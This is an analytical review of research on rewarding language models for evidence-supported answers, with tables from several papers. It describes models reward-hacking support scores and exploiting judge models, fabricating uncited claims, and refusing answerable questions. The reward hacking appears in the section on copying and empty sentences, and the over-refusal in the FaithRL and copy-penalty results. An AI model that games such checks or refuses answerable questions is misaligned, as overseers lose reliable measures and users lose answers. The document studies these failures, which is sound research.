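One view is that imitation teaches only the form of a faithful answer, and that a model learns to depend on its sources only if training contrasts good use of evidence with bad. There is considerable evidence for the first claim. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 reasoning traces about tables, in which each step cites specific cells. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the traces, and a program checked that the format was valid and the cells existed, but not whether the cells supported the steps. After training, about 99% of the models' citations pointed to real cells, but an entailment model gave them an average support score of only 0.22 out of 1. That score is probably too low, because the entailment model was given only the values in the cited cells. A cell containing "15" doesn't by itself support the statement that a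 team had 15 wins.

*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) found a similar split when models faced conflicting evidence. After fine-tuning, the models kept writing traces and citations even when given a 40-word prompt that mentioned neither. But they adopted the reference answer more often than before in only 7 of 12 configurations, about what chance would produce. Xu and colleagues got a worse result from fine-tuning on filtered traces, which raised accuracy but made models ignore changed documents more often.

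*REFACT* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's cited reasoning improved their answers about long documents more than fine-tuning on answers alone. However, better answers don't establish that the models relied more on the text.

Chuang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they could use the same selected citations for both kinds of training. These are the citation scores on HotpotQA:

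| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond LongCite | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| Imitate the selected citations | 68.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 |
| Prefer selected to original citations | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 |
| The same, without matching citation lengths | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 |
| Prefer original to randomly shifted citations | 40.5 | 50.5 | 41.6 |

Imitation produced more than half of the gain in F1 and nearly all of the gain in recall. Preference optimization mostly improved precision, perhaps because the model learned from the rejected responses which sentences to leave out.

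The last two rows show that training on preference pairs can also make citations worse. The selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so without a correction the model learned to cite more text. Chuang and colleagues corrected for this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the rejected responses. Creating rejected responses by shifting citations at random produced mistakes unlike the model's own, and training on those pairs made its citations far worse than before.

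Deletion can also produce examples for supervised fine-tuning. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 11,000 of its own answers, using ContextCite's random deletions to choose the citations. The fine-tuned model had a citation F1 of 65.7, compared with 19.7 for the original model when prompted to cite. But answer correctness fell from 71.7 to 64.6, probably because the training data contained no general instruction examples.

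The two answers in a preference pair may also differ in ways that have little to do with the source. Front, a method described in *C²-Cite* (2026), uses GPT-written cited answers as the preferred ones and a weaker model's as the rejected ones, so the preferred answer may simply be better written. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) trains on people's judgements of which sentences need a citation, which teaches a model where readers expect one, whether or not the cited source shaped the sentence.

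*Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) measured how much the context contributes to a model's preference for the better answer, mainly in models that read images. For existing preference methods, the contribution was close to zero, and models with lower contributions hallucinated more. The paper adds a training term that makes the model favour the better answer more strongly with the full input than with a degraded one. This substantially reduced mentions of objects that weren't in the image, and the paper reports that the method also extends to text.

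Ordinary fine-tuning on paired documents like those of Xu and colleagues also penalizes a model for ignoring the source, so contrast and deletion are not the only methods that do. In practice, that penalty may be too weak. Even with paired documents, their trained model kept its original answer more often than the untrained one did when the document changed.

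## Reinforcement learning with rewards for supported reasoning

Rewards based only on the final answer don't measure whether the documents support the reasoning, so some researchers have added a check for this to the reward. The check can cancel the credit for a correct answer, add a small bonus, or change how much each reasoning step contributes to an update. These methods usually raise support scores with little loss of overall accuracy, but few of the papers test whether the models also depend more on their evidence.

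### No credit without support

*MedAgent-R1* describes a medical agent that searches clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts. The agent then writes an evidence summary, in which each claim should cite a numbered search result, and an answer. An entailment model scores each claim c:

faith(c) = the highest probability that any one result cited for c entails c

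A claim without a citation scores 0. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness reward r_faith is the average of the scores. If even one claim falls short, r_faith is −0.5. The full reward is

R = r_acc × gate + 0.2 r_valid + 0.5 r_faith + 0.1 r_concise

Here r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the gate is 1 if r_faith is positive and 0 otherwise. The term r_valid is the share of searches that returned something relevant. The term r_concise falls from 0 to −1 as the number of searches rises to eight, to discourage the agent from collecting many results in the hope that one fits.

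Suppose the agent makes four relevant searches, and its claims score 0.9 on average when all of them pass:

| Answer | Claims | Reward with the gate | Reward without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All supported | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Correct | One unsupported | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | All supported | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | One unsupported | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The gate makes a wrong answer with full support earn more than a correct answer with one unsupported claim, reversing the order of their rewards. The check also considers only one search result at a time, so a claim that combines facts from two results fails even if it cites both.

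The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 38,000 example searches that GPT-4o had planned and a larger Qwen model had carried out. They kept only examples with correct answers and well-supported claims. They then trained the model with GRPO on 12,000 other questions, sampling eight attempts at each. They also trained a second copy of the fine-tuned model, rewarding only correct answers.

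GPT-5.5 judged the claims on 800 questions. The fabrication rate is the share of claims that have no citation or whose citations don't support them. The last column shows how much the claims overlap with those that physicians thought a good evidence summary should contain.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Overlap with physicians' claims (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
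| Outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward without r_faith or the gate | 74.8% | 28.5% | 61.3 |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Outcome-only training raised accuracy by five points and nearly doubled the fabrication rate. The full reward kept the accuracy gain and cut fabrication to well below its starting level. The bonus for faithful claims accounts for about two thirds of the reduction (from 28.5% to 12.8%), and the gate for the rest. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with fabrication rates of 15.2% after fine-tuning, 30.5% after outcome-only training and 4.3% with the full reward.

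In one example, the patient had diabetes and a previous heart attack. The outcome-only agent found a treatment guideline and cited it correctly. It then added, without a citation, that the drug empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The agent trained with the full reward searched for the trial and reported the 38% correctly. Both agents recommended the same treatment.

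The difference also affected advice to patients. On 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, outcome-only training raised GPT-5.5's accuracy score from 56.3 to 65.8 but its safety score only from 50.5 to 51.3. Training with the full reward raised the safety score to 64.5.

### A score for each link in a search

The gate checks the finished summary and ignores the reasoning between searches. *Beyond Correctness* introduces VERITAS, a method that scores three links in a search agent's work:

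- **Thought to search.** Does the query follow from the thought before it? Either an entailment model or a model judge decides.
- **Information to thought.** Does the thought after a search make proper use of the results? A model judge decides.
- **Thought to answer.** Does the last thought support the answer? The main test is whether the answer appears word for word in that thought.

The definition of information to thought requires valid use of the results, but the judge is instructed to check only whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information". A thought based on a misreading of the results might therefore pass.

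Before training anything, the researchers scored existing search agents on HotpotQA, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 1 as a perfect score. DeSA is an agent whose training separates searching from answering.

| Agent | Exact answers | Information to thought | Thought to search | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 0.564 | 0.817 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 0.236 | 0.827 | 0.122 |
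| ReSearch | 40.6% | 0.586 | 0.808 | 0.912 |
| DeSA-7B | 42.4% | 0.160 | 0.256 | 0.485 |

The agents' accuracy differs by three points, while their scores for using search results range from 0.160 to 0.586. A low score can reflect missing reasoning as well as false reasoning. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward often wrote its next query without discussing the documents, and it kept searching until it ran out of turns. In other cases, the agent misreported what it had found. When asked about Louisa Goldman's husband, Search-R1 retrieved a page that named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as a banker's parents, then wrote that there was no information about her husband.

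*Beyond Correctness* doesn't give scores for these agents before reinforcement learning, so the table can't show that outcome rewards lowered them.

VERITAS adds two of the three scores to Search-R1's reward:

R = r_EM + 0.05 r_info + 0.02 r_answer

r_EM is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference. The researchers left out the link from thought to search because they considered it strong already. The link was strong in Search-R1, the agent they were training, but not in DeSA. The weights are small, so if each score runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with perfect reasoning earns 0.07, and a correct answer with no faithful reasoning earns 1. Unlike the gate in *MedAgent-R1*, this reward always favours the correct answer.

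Claude would have been too slow and expensive to run during training, so a smaller model took its place. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 24,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts, and it agreed with Claude on 89.9% of new examples. They trained the agent with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that uses a separate model to estimate expected rewards. The faithfulness scores counted for nothing in the first pass through the data and then phased in over half a pass. The averages over seven question sets were:

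| Reward | Exact answers | Information to thought | Thought to search | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 0.608 | 0.846 | 0.808 |
| Plus r_info | 44.7% | 0.697 | 0.842 | 0.869 |
| Plus r_answer | 43.9% | 0.652 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| Plus both | 44.5% | 0.693 | 0.856 | 0.870 |
| Plus r_info from the start | 43.3% | 0.766 | not reported | not reported |

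Rewarding the use of search results with r_info raised the score for that use by about nine points and accuracy by 1.6 points. The small gain in accuracy is probably real, because three training runs with r_info gave accuracies of 44.2% to 44.6%, but the comparison includes only one run of Search-R1. The reward for the last link added little, because r_info alone raised the last link's score just as much.

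The gains were uneven. On Natural Questions, which was part of the training data, the score for information to thought rose from 0.762 to 0.933. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several documents, it barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.354. Applying r_info from the start raised that score to 0.595, but accuracy was 1.4 points lower than with the gradual schedule. The researchers therefore treat the higher scores from early rewards as a sign that the agent exploited them. But accuracy with early rewards was still slightly above Search-R1's, so the gradual schedule may also have given up some real improvement in faithfulness.

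### Credit for each step

Outcome-only GRPO reinforces a bad step whenever the final answer is right. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, scale the update for each token by a factor M, which depends on the step that contains the token:

M = V + α(1 − V) if the answer's advantage A is positive

M = (1 − V) + αV if A is zero or negative

V is 1 if the evidence supports the step and 0 if it does not. At α = 1 the factor is always 1, which is ordinary GRPO. Gui and colleagues got the best results with α = 0, which has these effects:

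| | Supported step | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| Answer scored above the group average | Full reinforcement | No update |
| Answer scored at or below the average | No update | Full penalty |

For example, one training question is when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died. According to the evidence, Freddie Mercury wrote the song and died in 1991. If the model correctly names Mercury but then writes that he died in 1992, training penalizes the second step but not the first. If it answers 1991 but includes a true remark about Mercury's childhood, training doesn't reinforce the remark, because the evidence doesn't include it.

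Llama-3.3-70B determines V by comparing each sentence with a list of the facts needed for the answer. The list comes from annotations in MuSiQue, the training dataset, so the method needs questions whose reasoning someone has already broken into steps.

Gui and colleagues also changed the reward for the final answer. Some of their questions can't be answered from the supplied documents, and the correct response to these is "I don't know". Before training, a share x₀ of the model's responses were correct and a share y₀ were wrong answers, which they call hallucinations. During training, a correct response earns y₀, an unnecessary refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −x₀.

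This makes guessing unattractive. If the model has a probability p of being right on an answerable question, answering beats refusing only if

p y₀ > (1 − p) x₀, or p > x₀ / (x₀ + y₀)

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially answered 59.2% of MuSiQue's test questions correctly and 16.3% incorrectly. At those rates, it should answer only if it is more than 78% likely to be right. An ordinary reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else makes every guess worthwhile, however unlikely it is to be right.

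The theory behind the method assumes that each question has a unique minimal set of facts that answers it, that a trace using all of those facts reaches the correct answer, and that a trace using only those facts never gives a wrong answer. Gui and colleagues tested the last two assumptions on 39,876 MuSiQue questions. Before training, 72.9% of the traces that used all the facts were correct, and 89.5% of the traces that used only those facts avoided a wrong answer. After training, these figures rose to 91.2% and 96.1%.

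They conclude that the assumptions largely hold. But about 94% of the trained model's responses on the MuSiQue test set avoided a wrong answer, so staying within the evidence makes little visible difference. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. Using all the facts seems to matter more, since 75.7% of the model's test responses were correct.

The main results are averages over MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. TruthRL is an earlier method that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and treats unnecessary refusals as neutral.

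| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, correct | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong | Qwen2.5-7B, correct | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 81.2% | 13.1% | 82.2% | 9.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The paper's summary reports that FaithRL lowers hallucinations by 4.7 points and raises correctness by 1.6 points compared with GRPO and TruthRL. Wrong answers fall in both models, but correctness rises only in Llama.

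"Correct" also includes correct refusals. Separating the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones, and averaging over the three datasets, reveals a cost:

| Model and training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 78.2% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FaithRL | 70.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 94.1% |
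| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 80.2% | 13.3% | 6.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FaithRL | 77.0% | 11.3% | 11.8% | 91.7% |

The Qwen model trained with FaithRL refused about a fifth of the questions it could have answered from the documents, nearly four times as many as with GRPO. This is not visible in overall correctness because the additional correct refusals raise that score.

The share of supported reasoning steps in Qwen's output rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while GRPO and TruthRL produced no meaningful change. Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the new reward. On its own, it cut Qwen's wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%, while the step factor alone cut them to 12.0% and the two together cut them to 7.3%. Either change alone lowered correctness by three to five points, but the combination kept it level. Checking the steps added 13.7% to the computing time.

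Gui and colleagues also tested both models on mathematics, which this training did not include. On the school problems in GSM8K, the model trained with FaithRL scored 86.9% and the one trained with GRPO scored 72.3%. The shares of their steps that matched the reference solution were 74.1% and 67.5%, respectively. Gui and colleagues don't report the untrained model's scores, so the gap may be because FaithRL improved the model's mathematics or because GRPO damaged it.

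### Answers, citations and refusals

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards for answers, citations and refusals in a method called Ground-GRPO. For an answerable question, each statement that contains a reference answer earns 0.5. A correct citation on that statement adds 0.5, and an incorrect one subtracts 0.5, so a correct statement with an incorrect citation scores zero. Statements without a reference answer also score zero, whatever they cite.

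The model also earns points for keeping its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags. If it breaks the format, it loses the answer and citation rewards. Training begins with 300 answerable questions, followed by a second stage with 3,000 questions, split equally between answerable and unanswerable ones. In the second stage, answering an answerable question earns 0.5, and refusing an unanswerable one earns up to 1, depending on how closely the wording matches a standard refusal.

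Sim and colleagues tested the method on ExpertQA, a set of expert questions they did not use in training. The scores are out of 100. The refusal score reflects whether the model answers and refuses the right questions, and the overall score averages the other three scores.

| Model | Answer correctness | Refusals | Citations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 35.3 → 32.9 | 26.3 → 26.3 | 52.8 → 46.3 | 38.1 → 35.2 |
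| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 39.2 → 33.9 | 42.2 → 52.9 | 40.8 → 52.3 | 40.7 → 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 37.0 → 29.6 | 26.0 → 70.6 | 54.2 → 82.5 | 39.1 → 60.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 40.3 → 39.6 | 43.7 → 60.9 | 42.7 → 57.1 | 42.2 → 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reasoning | 36.2 → 19.3 | 34.3 → 23.9 | 48.2 → 47.5 | 39.6 → 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 33.0 → 38.0 | 26.6 → 63.8 | 23.5 → 39.4 | 27.7 → 47.1 |

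All three reasoning models improved overall, but only one of the three without reasoning did. The gains came from refusals and citations, while answer correctness fell in five of the six models. After training, the Llama model without reasoning answered every question, even when its documents didn't contain the answer.

The penalty for bad citations unexpectedly led the two Qwen3 models to refuse more questions. When Sim and colleagues removed it, both models answered nearly every question. On QAMPARI, Qwen3-8B's refusal score fell from 67.96 to 22.78, exactly the score of a model that never refuses. Only 295 of the test's 1,000 questions are answerable, so answering everything gives an F1 score of 45.56 for answering and 0 for refusing, which average to 22.78. The penalty applies only to answerable questions, so it must have encouraged refusals indirectly, perhaps by making answers less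 rewarding in general.

Fine-tuning on GPT-4's cited answers was sometimes better than reinforcement learning. The version of Qwen3-8B without reasoning scored 60.8 overall on QAMPARI after fine-tuning and 44.0 after Ground-GRPO. On ELI5, which has longer answers, it scored higher after Ground-GRPO (54.7) than after fine-tuning (43.0).

Some trained models also contradicted their own reasoning. Asked who had scored the most goals in football, one model concluded in its reasoning trace that Josef Bican had, with 805, but then replied that it couldn't find an answer. Sim and colleagues added a reward for traces that entail the model's decision to answer or refuse. Agreement between trace and decision rose by 8% on average, while the overall score fell by 1.2%.

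Long research reports rarely have a short reference answer to compare against. DR Tulu, a deep research system from November 2025, uses a claim-by-claim citation reward and rubrics that evolve during training. A claim-by-claim reward can cover the background statements that Ground-GRPO's reward ignores.

### How closely the scores resemble the rewards

All of these rewards check support, so a post-rationalized answer can earn the full reward. *MedAgent-R1* acknowledges this and claims only to enforce support. The training might still make a model depend more on its evidence, because reading a passage is a good way to write claims that it supports. But higher support scores can't establish that, and the scores often come from the same kind of check as the reward:

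| Method | Source of the reward for support | Source of the support scores | Human check | Test that changes the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgent-R1 | Entailment model | GPT-5.5, repeated with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Physicians, on claims and whole outputs | Search results replaced or removed |
| VERITAS | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | The same model | One researcher, on 100 verdicts | None |
| FaithRL | Llama-3.3-70B | Apparently the same model | None reported | Missing documents, on some questions |
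| Ground-GRPO | Entailment model | Citation recall and precision | None reported | Unanswerable questions only |

The problem is clearest for VERITAS. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the existing agents, but the fine-tuned model that supplied the reward also measured the gains after training. An agent that had learned to exploit that model's mistakes would appear to have improved. One of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand and agreed with the model on 91, but those examples came from Search-R1, before VERITAS training could have taught the agent to exploit them. The model's scores also vary between evaluations. Its information-to-thought score for Search-R1 on HotpotQA was 0.575 in one and 0.614 in another, a difference almost half as large as the average gain.

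*MedAgent-R1* uses a different judge, which makes it less likely that the gains reflect one model's quirks. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fabrication rates of 32.5% for the outcome-only agent and 5.2% for the agent with the full reward, close to GPT-5.5's figures. But the reward and the fabrication rate both measure whether any single cited result supports the claim, so a second judge can't reveal a property that neither measures.

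*MedAgent-R1* has the most extensive human checks. Two physicians judged 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3%. They rejected 29.9% of the outcome-only agent's claims and 5.2% of the full-reward agent's. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so both figures should be higher than the overall rates, but they are almost the same. The figures are therefore better evidence that the difference is large than of its exact size. Three physicians also rated outputs on 200 questions without knowing which model had written them. They gave the full-reward agent an average of 4.32 out of 5 for its use of evidence and the outcome-only agent 2.87.

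Only *MedAgent-R1* has a direct causal test. The researchers replaced the agents' search results with results for other questions, or removed the content altogether:

| Training | Accuracy with the agent's own results | With irrelevant results | With results removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

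The test used 800 questions, but the scores in the first column match the full-benchmark averages to two decimal places. The drops may therefore compare scores on different sets of questions. The other two columns don't have this problem and still show a clear difference. With irrelevant results, the agent with the full reward was 10.9 points less accurate than the outcome-only agent.

Outcome-only training also raised accuracy more with irrelevant results (8.1 points) than with the agent's own results (4.9 points), so much of the gain had little to do with reading. The full reward had the opposite effect, which is good evidence that rewarding support can make an agent depend more on evidence. This doesn't show that each citation points to the text its claim is based on. The agent trained with the full reward still answered more than half of the questions correctly when it had nothing relevant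 to read.

FaithRL's unanswerable questions offer a weaker test. Gui and colleagues made them by removing one necessary document from questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, so a model that depends on its documents should refuse to answer. FaithRL increased refusals of these questions, but also of answerable ones. For Qwen, the gap between the two refusal rates shrank from 82 points with GRPO to 73 with FaithRL, so the model became more cautious but no better at detecting missing evidence. For Llama, the gap grew from 75 to 80 points. Gui and colleagues also discarded any question that untrained Qwen could still answer at least once in 32 attempts after the document was removed. This keeps the labels accurate but excludes many of the questions that a model could answer from memory while ignoring the documents.

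Xu and colleagues edited the evidence to support a different answer. None of the four papers did this, so none measured evidence bypass.

### Why outcome-only training doesn't always increase fabrication

In *MedAgent-R1*, outcome-only training nearly doubled the fabrication rate. Khan and Bhuyan planted words from a claim in another passage and found no reliable change in how often trained search agents moved their citations. Both studies tested Search-R1. Its fabrication rate on the medical questions was 25.2%, compared with 17.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ordinary retrieval. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also the base model in Khan and Bhuyan's test.

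Part of the explanation is that the two tests count different failures. A claim without a citation adds to the fabrication rate, but Khan and Bhuyan discarded answers with uncited sentences. Among the models in *MedAgent-R1*, the share of claims with a citation ranged from 72% to 98%. The paper doesn't divide the 31.8% into missing and unsupportive citations, so missing ones could account for most of it. In the empagliflozin example, both unsupported claims lacked a citation.

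The training differed too. The medical agent learned to cite during fine-tuning and kept writing cited summaries during reinforcement learning, when the reward depended only on the outcome and not on whether the citations were accurate. Search-R1's training format has no citations, so there was no learned citation behavior for that training to degrade. Khan and Bhuyan introduced citations only at test time, through their prompt.

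Memory was probably also more useful to the medical agent. It answered mostly multiple-choice questions from medical exams, many of which it could answer without searching, and it decided how much to look up. In the planting test, the passages were fixed and the models could decline to answer. Gui and colleagues also supplied the documents and rewarded refusals when the evidence was incomplete, which makes answering from memory less rewarding. In their experiment, ordinary GRPO left the share of supported steps roughly unchanged.

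Domain may also matter, because Search-R1 had no medical training and was using an unfamiliar search tool when *MedAgent-R1* tested it. Running the planting test on the medical agent before and after outcome-only training would help distinguish these explanations. If the training mainly made the agent leave citations out, planting should be no more likely to change the remaining citations than it was before training.

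## How models exploit rewards for supported claims

A model can raise its support score without getting better at using evidence, most easily by copying the evidence. Gao and colleagues had already found that an answer repeating the top passage scores almost perfectly on citations. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows that models learn this shortcut during reinforcement learning, and that they learn other shortcuts when copying is blocked.

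### Why copying pays

Pham and colleagues reward a model according to the share of sentences in its answer that an entailment model accepts as supported by the passages. They call a sentence "copied" if at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and "authored" otherwise.

Before any training, the researchers sampled eight answers per question from four models with up to nine billion parameters. On ASQA, the entailment model rejected 15.3% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Across all four models and four datasets, sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones. Entailment models may favour familiar wording, but human labels on RAGTruth also show a gap, with errors in 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves and 1.9% of copied ones.

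Some rewards favor copying by design. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, the instructions for the model judge describe a fully supported statement and its source as "almost identical".

The effect on the reward follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c and s_a be the shares of each kind that the passages support, and let ρ = n_c / n be the share of sentences that are copied. Then the reward is

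R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a) / n = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences have more support than authored ones, the reward rises with every sentence the model copies instead of writing. Here is an invented example with 100 sentences:

| Model | Copied sentences | Support, copied | Support, authored | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 95% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Copies more | 80 | 95% | 80% | 0.92 |
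| Copies more and writes worse | 80 | 95% | 75% | 0.91 |

In the second row, the reward rises by nine points although the model's own sentences are no more reliable, and the number of supported sentences the model writes itself falls from 64 to 16. In the third row, the reward rises by eight points even though the model's own sentences become less reliable.

### What training did

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. The table below shows the results for ASQA. An empty sentence is one that the entailment model accepts as supported by the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Empty sentences are given as a share of supported authored sentences. Exact match is the share of short reference answers that appear in the response.

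| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| Preference optimization | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

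Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. By the end, 81% of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying alone can't explain the whole rise, because a model that copied every sentence would score about 96 at the support rates measured before training. Some of the gain must have come from choosing sentences that were easier to support, and a 14-word answer makes few claims that could be wrong.

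Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped copying and instead exploited the reward with sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward reached 99.8, while its exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

These two results are extreme because Pham and colleagues had turned off the term in GRPO that penalizes drift from the original model. With that term at its usual strength, Qwen3.5-9B copied no more than before, but its answers became shorter and emptier, and it refused more than twice as often. A stronger penalty would not remove the problem. In theory, the best policy under a penalty of strength β gives each answer y a probability proportional to

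π₀(y) exp(R(y) / β)

where π₀ is the original model. For any β, this raises the probability of answers with a high R, however they earned it. Increasing β shrinks the shortcut and the intended improvement together.

The copy penalty was proportional to the share of copied words and just large enough to cancel the average advantage of copying. Qwen3.5-9B learned to refuse nearly two thirds of the questions under this penalty. The reward was still 92.0, so the entailment model must have accepted most of these refusals as supported. Across all five test datasets, the passages at least partly answered 47.2% of the questions that models trained with this penalty refused. Each shortcut seems to need its own countermeasure, just as *MedAgent-R1* needed a penalty to stop its agent from collecting too many search results.

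Preference optimization also increased copying. Even when Pham and colleagues used only pairs in which both answers copied about equally, the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

A more accurate judge would help only partly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to score well on lists of grading criteria and compared them with the original models. On medical questions, using a stronger judge during training cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. The trained models still beat the originals under the criteria but lost when judges compared the answers without the criteria, because the criteria left out some ways an answer can be bad.

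### Paying only for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues propose authored-sentence credit, which changes both the reward and the way GRPO compares outputs. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if it is empty, or if the entailment model gives a probability p of 0.5 or less that the passages support it. Otherwise its credit is

1 + log₂ p

This gives 0.26 at p = 0.6, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1, so training favours sentences that the entailment model accepts with confidence.

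Each sentence's credit is then compared with the credits of all the sentences in the eight answers to the same question. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer. Suppose one answer has a copied sentence and two supported authored ones, and another has two supported authored sentences and an unsupported one. Their rewards are 1 and 2/3. If every credited sentence has p = 1, the advantages are:

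| Sentence | GRPO | Authored-sentence credit |
|---|---|---|
| Copied, first answer | +1.00 | −1.41 |
| Supported and authored, first answer | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Supported and authored, second answer | −1.00 | +0.71 |
| Unsupported, second answer | −1.00 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and discourages two good sentences. In the sampled answers, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences that it affected, 75.5% of the authored sentences that were supported and not empty, and only 20.7% of the unsupported authored sentences. It distinguishes supported sentences from unsupported ones fairly well, but barely distinguishes copied sentences from supported authored ones.

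### Results across models and datasets

Pham and colleagues trained all four models on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested them on those two datasets and on three others: ELI5, ExpertQA and ClapNQ, a set of search questions with long answers. A different model, Gemma-4-31B, judged how many authored sentences were unsupported. The comparison includes a sentence reward, which scores each sentence for support but doesn't check for copying or emptiness. These are averages over the five datasets for two of the models:

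| Model and training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| Authored-sentence credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |
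| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 17.9% | 1.1 | 38.0% | 4.7% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 12.5% | 1.1 | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.4 | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.0 | 42.6% | 4.0% |
| Authored-sentence credit | 10.9% | 1.6 | 24.8% | 0.7% |

In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, authored-sentence credit lowered the error rate of authored sentences, by a median of 38%, and increased the number of supported ones, by a median of 46%. The trained models also copied less, wrote fewer empty sentences and refused less often than the originals in every combination.

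Authored-sentence credit has a less clear advantage in error rate than in quantity. On three of the four models, the sentence reward gave a lower average error rate. Pham and colleagues exclude a competing reward's result if copying, empty answers or refusals rose by more than three points, or if answers became more than 15% shorter. Under that rule, authored-sentence credit had the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. When the limit was ten points instead of three, it had the lowest in only eight.

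Both new tests seem necessary. When Pham and colleagues removed the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33.3% of its words, more than before training. When they removed the test for emptiness, its error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two human annotators checked one authored sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the same model after training with authored-sentence credit, without knowing which model had written which. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the trained model's, a fall of about a quarter. The automatic score from Gemma fell by 38% on the same dataset, from 27.9% to 17.4%, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than that score suggests.

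The annotators also compared whole answers. They preferred the trained models' answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original models' in 12, and the rest were ties. This difference is too small to rule out chance. Two model judges rated the trained and original models about equal.

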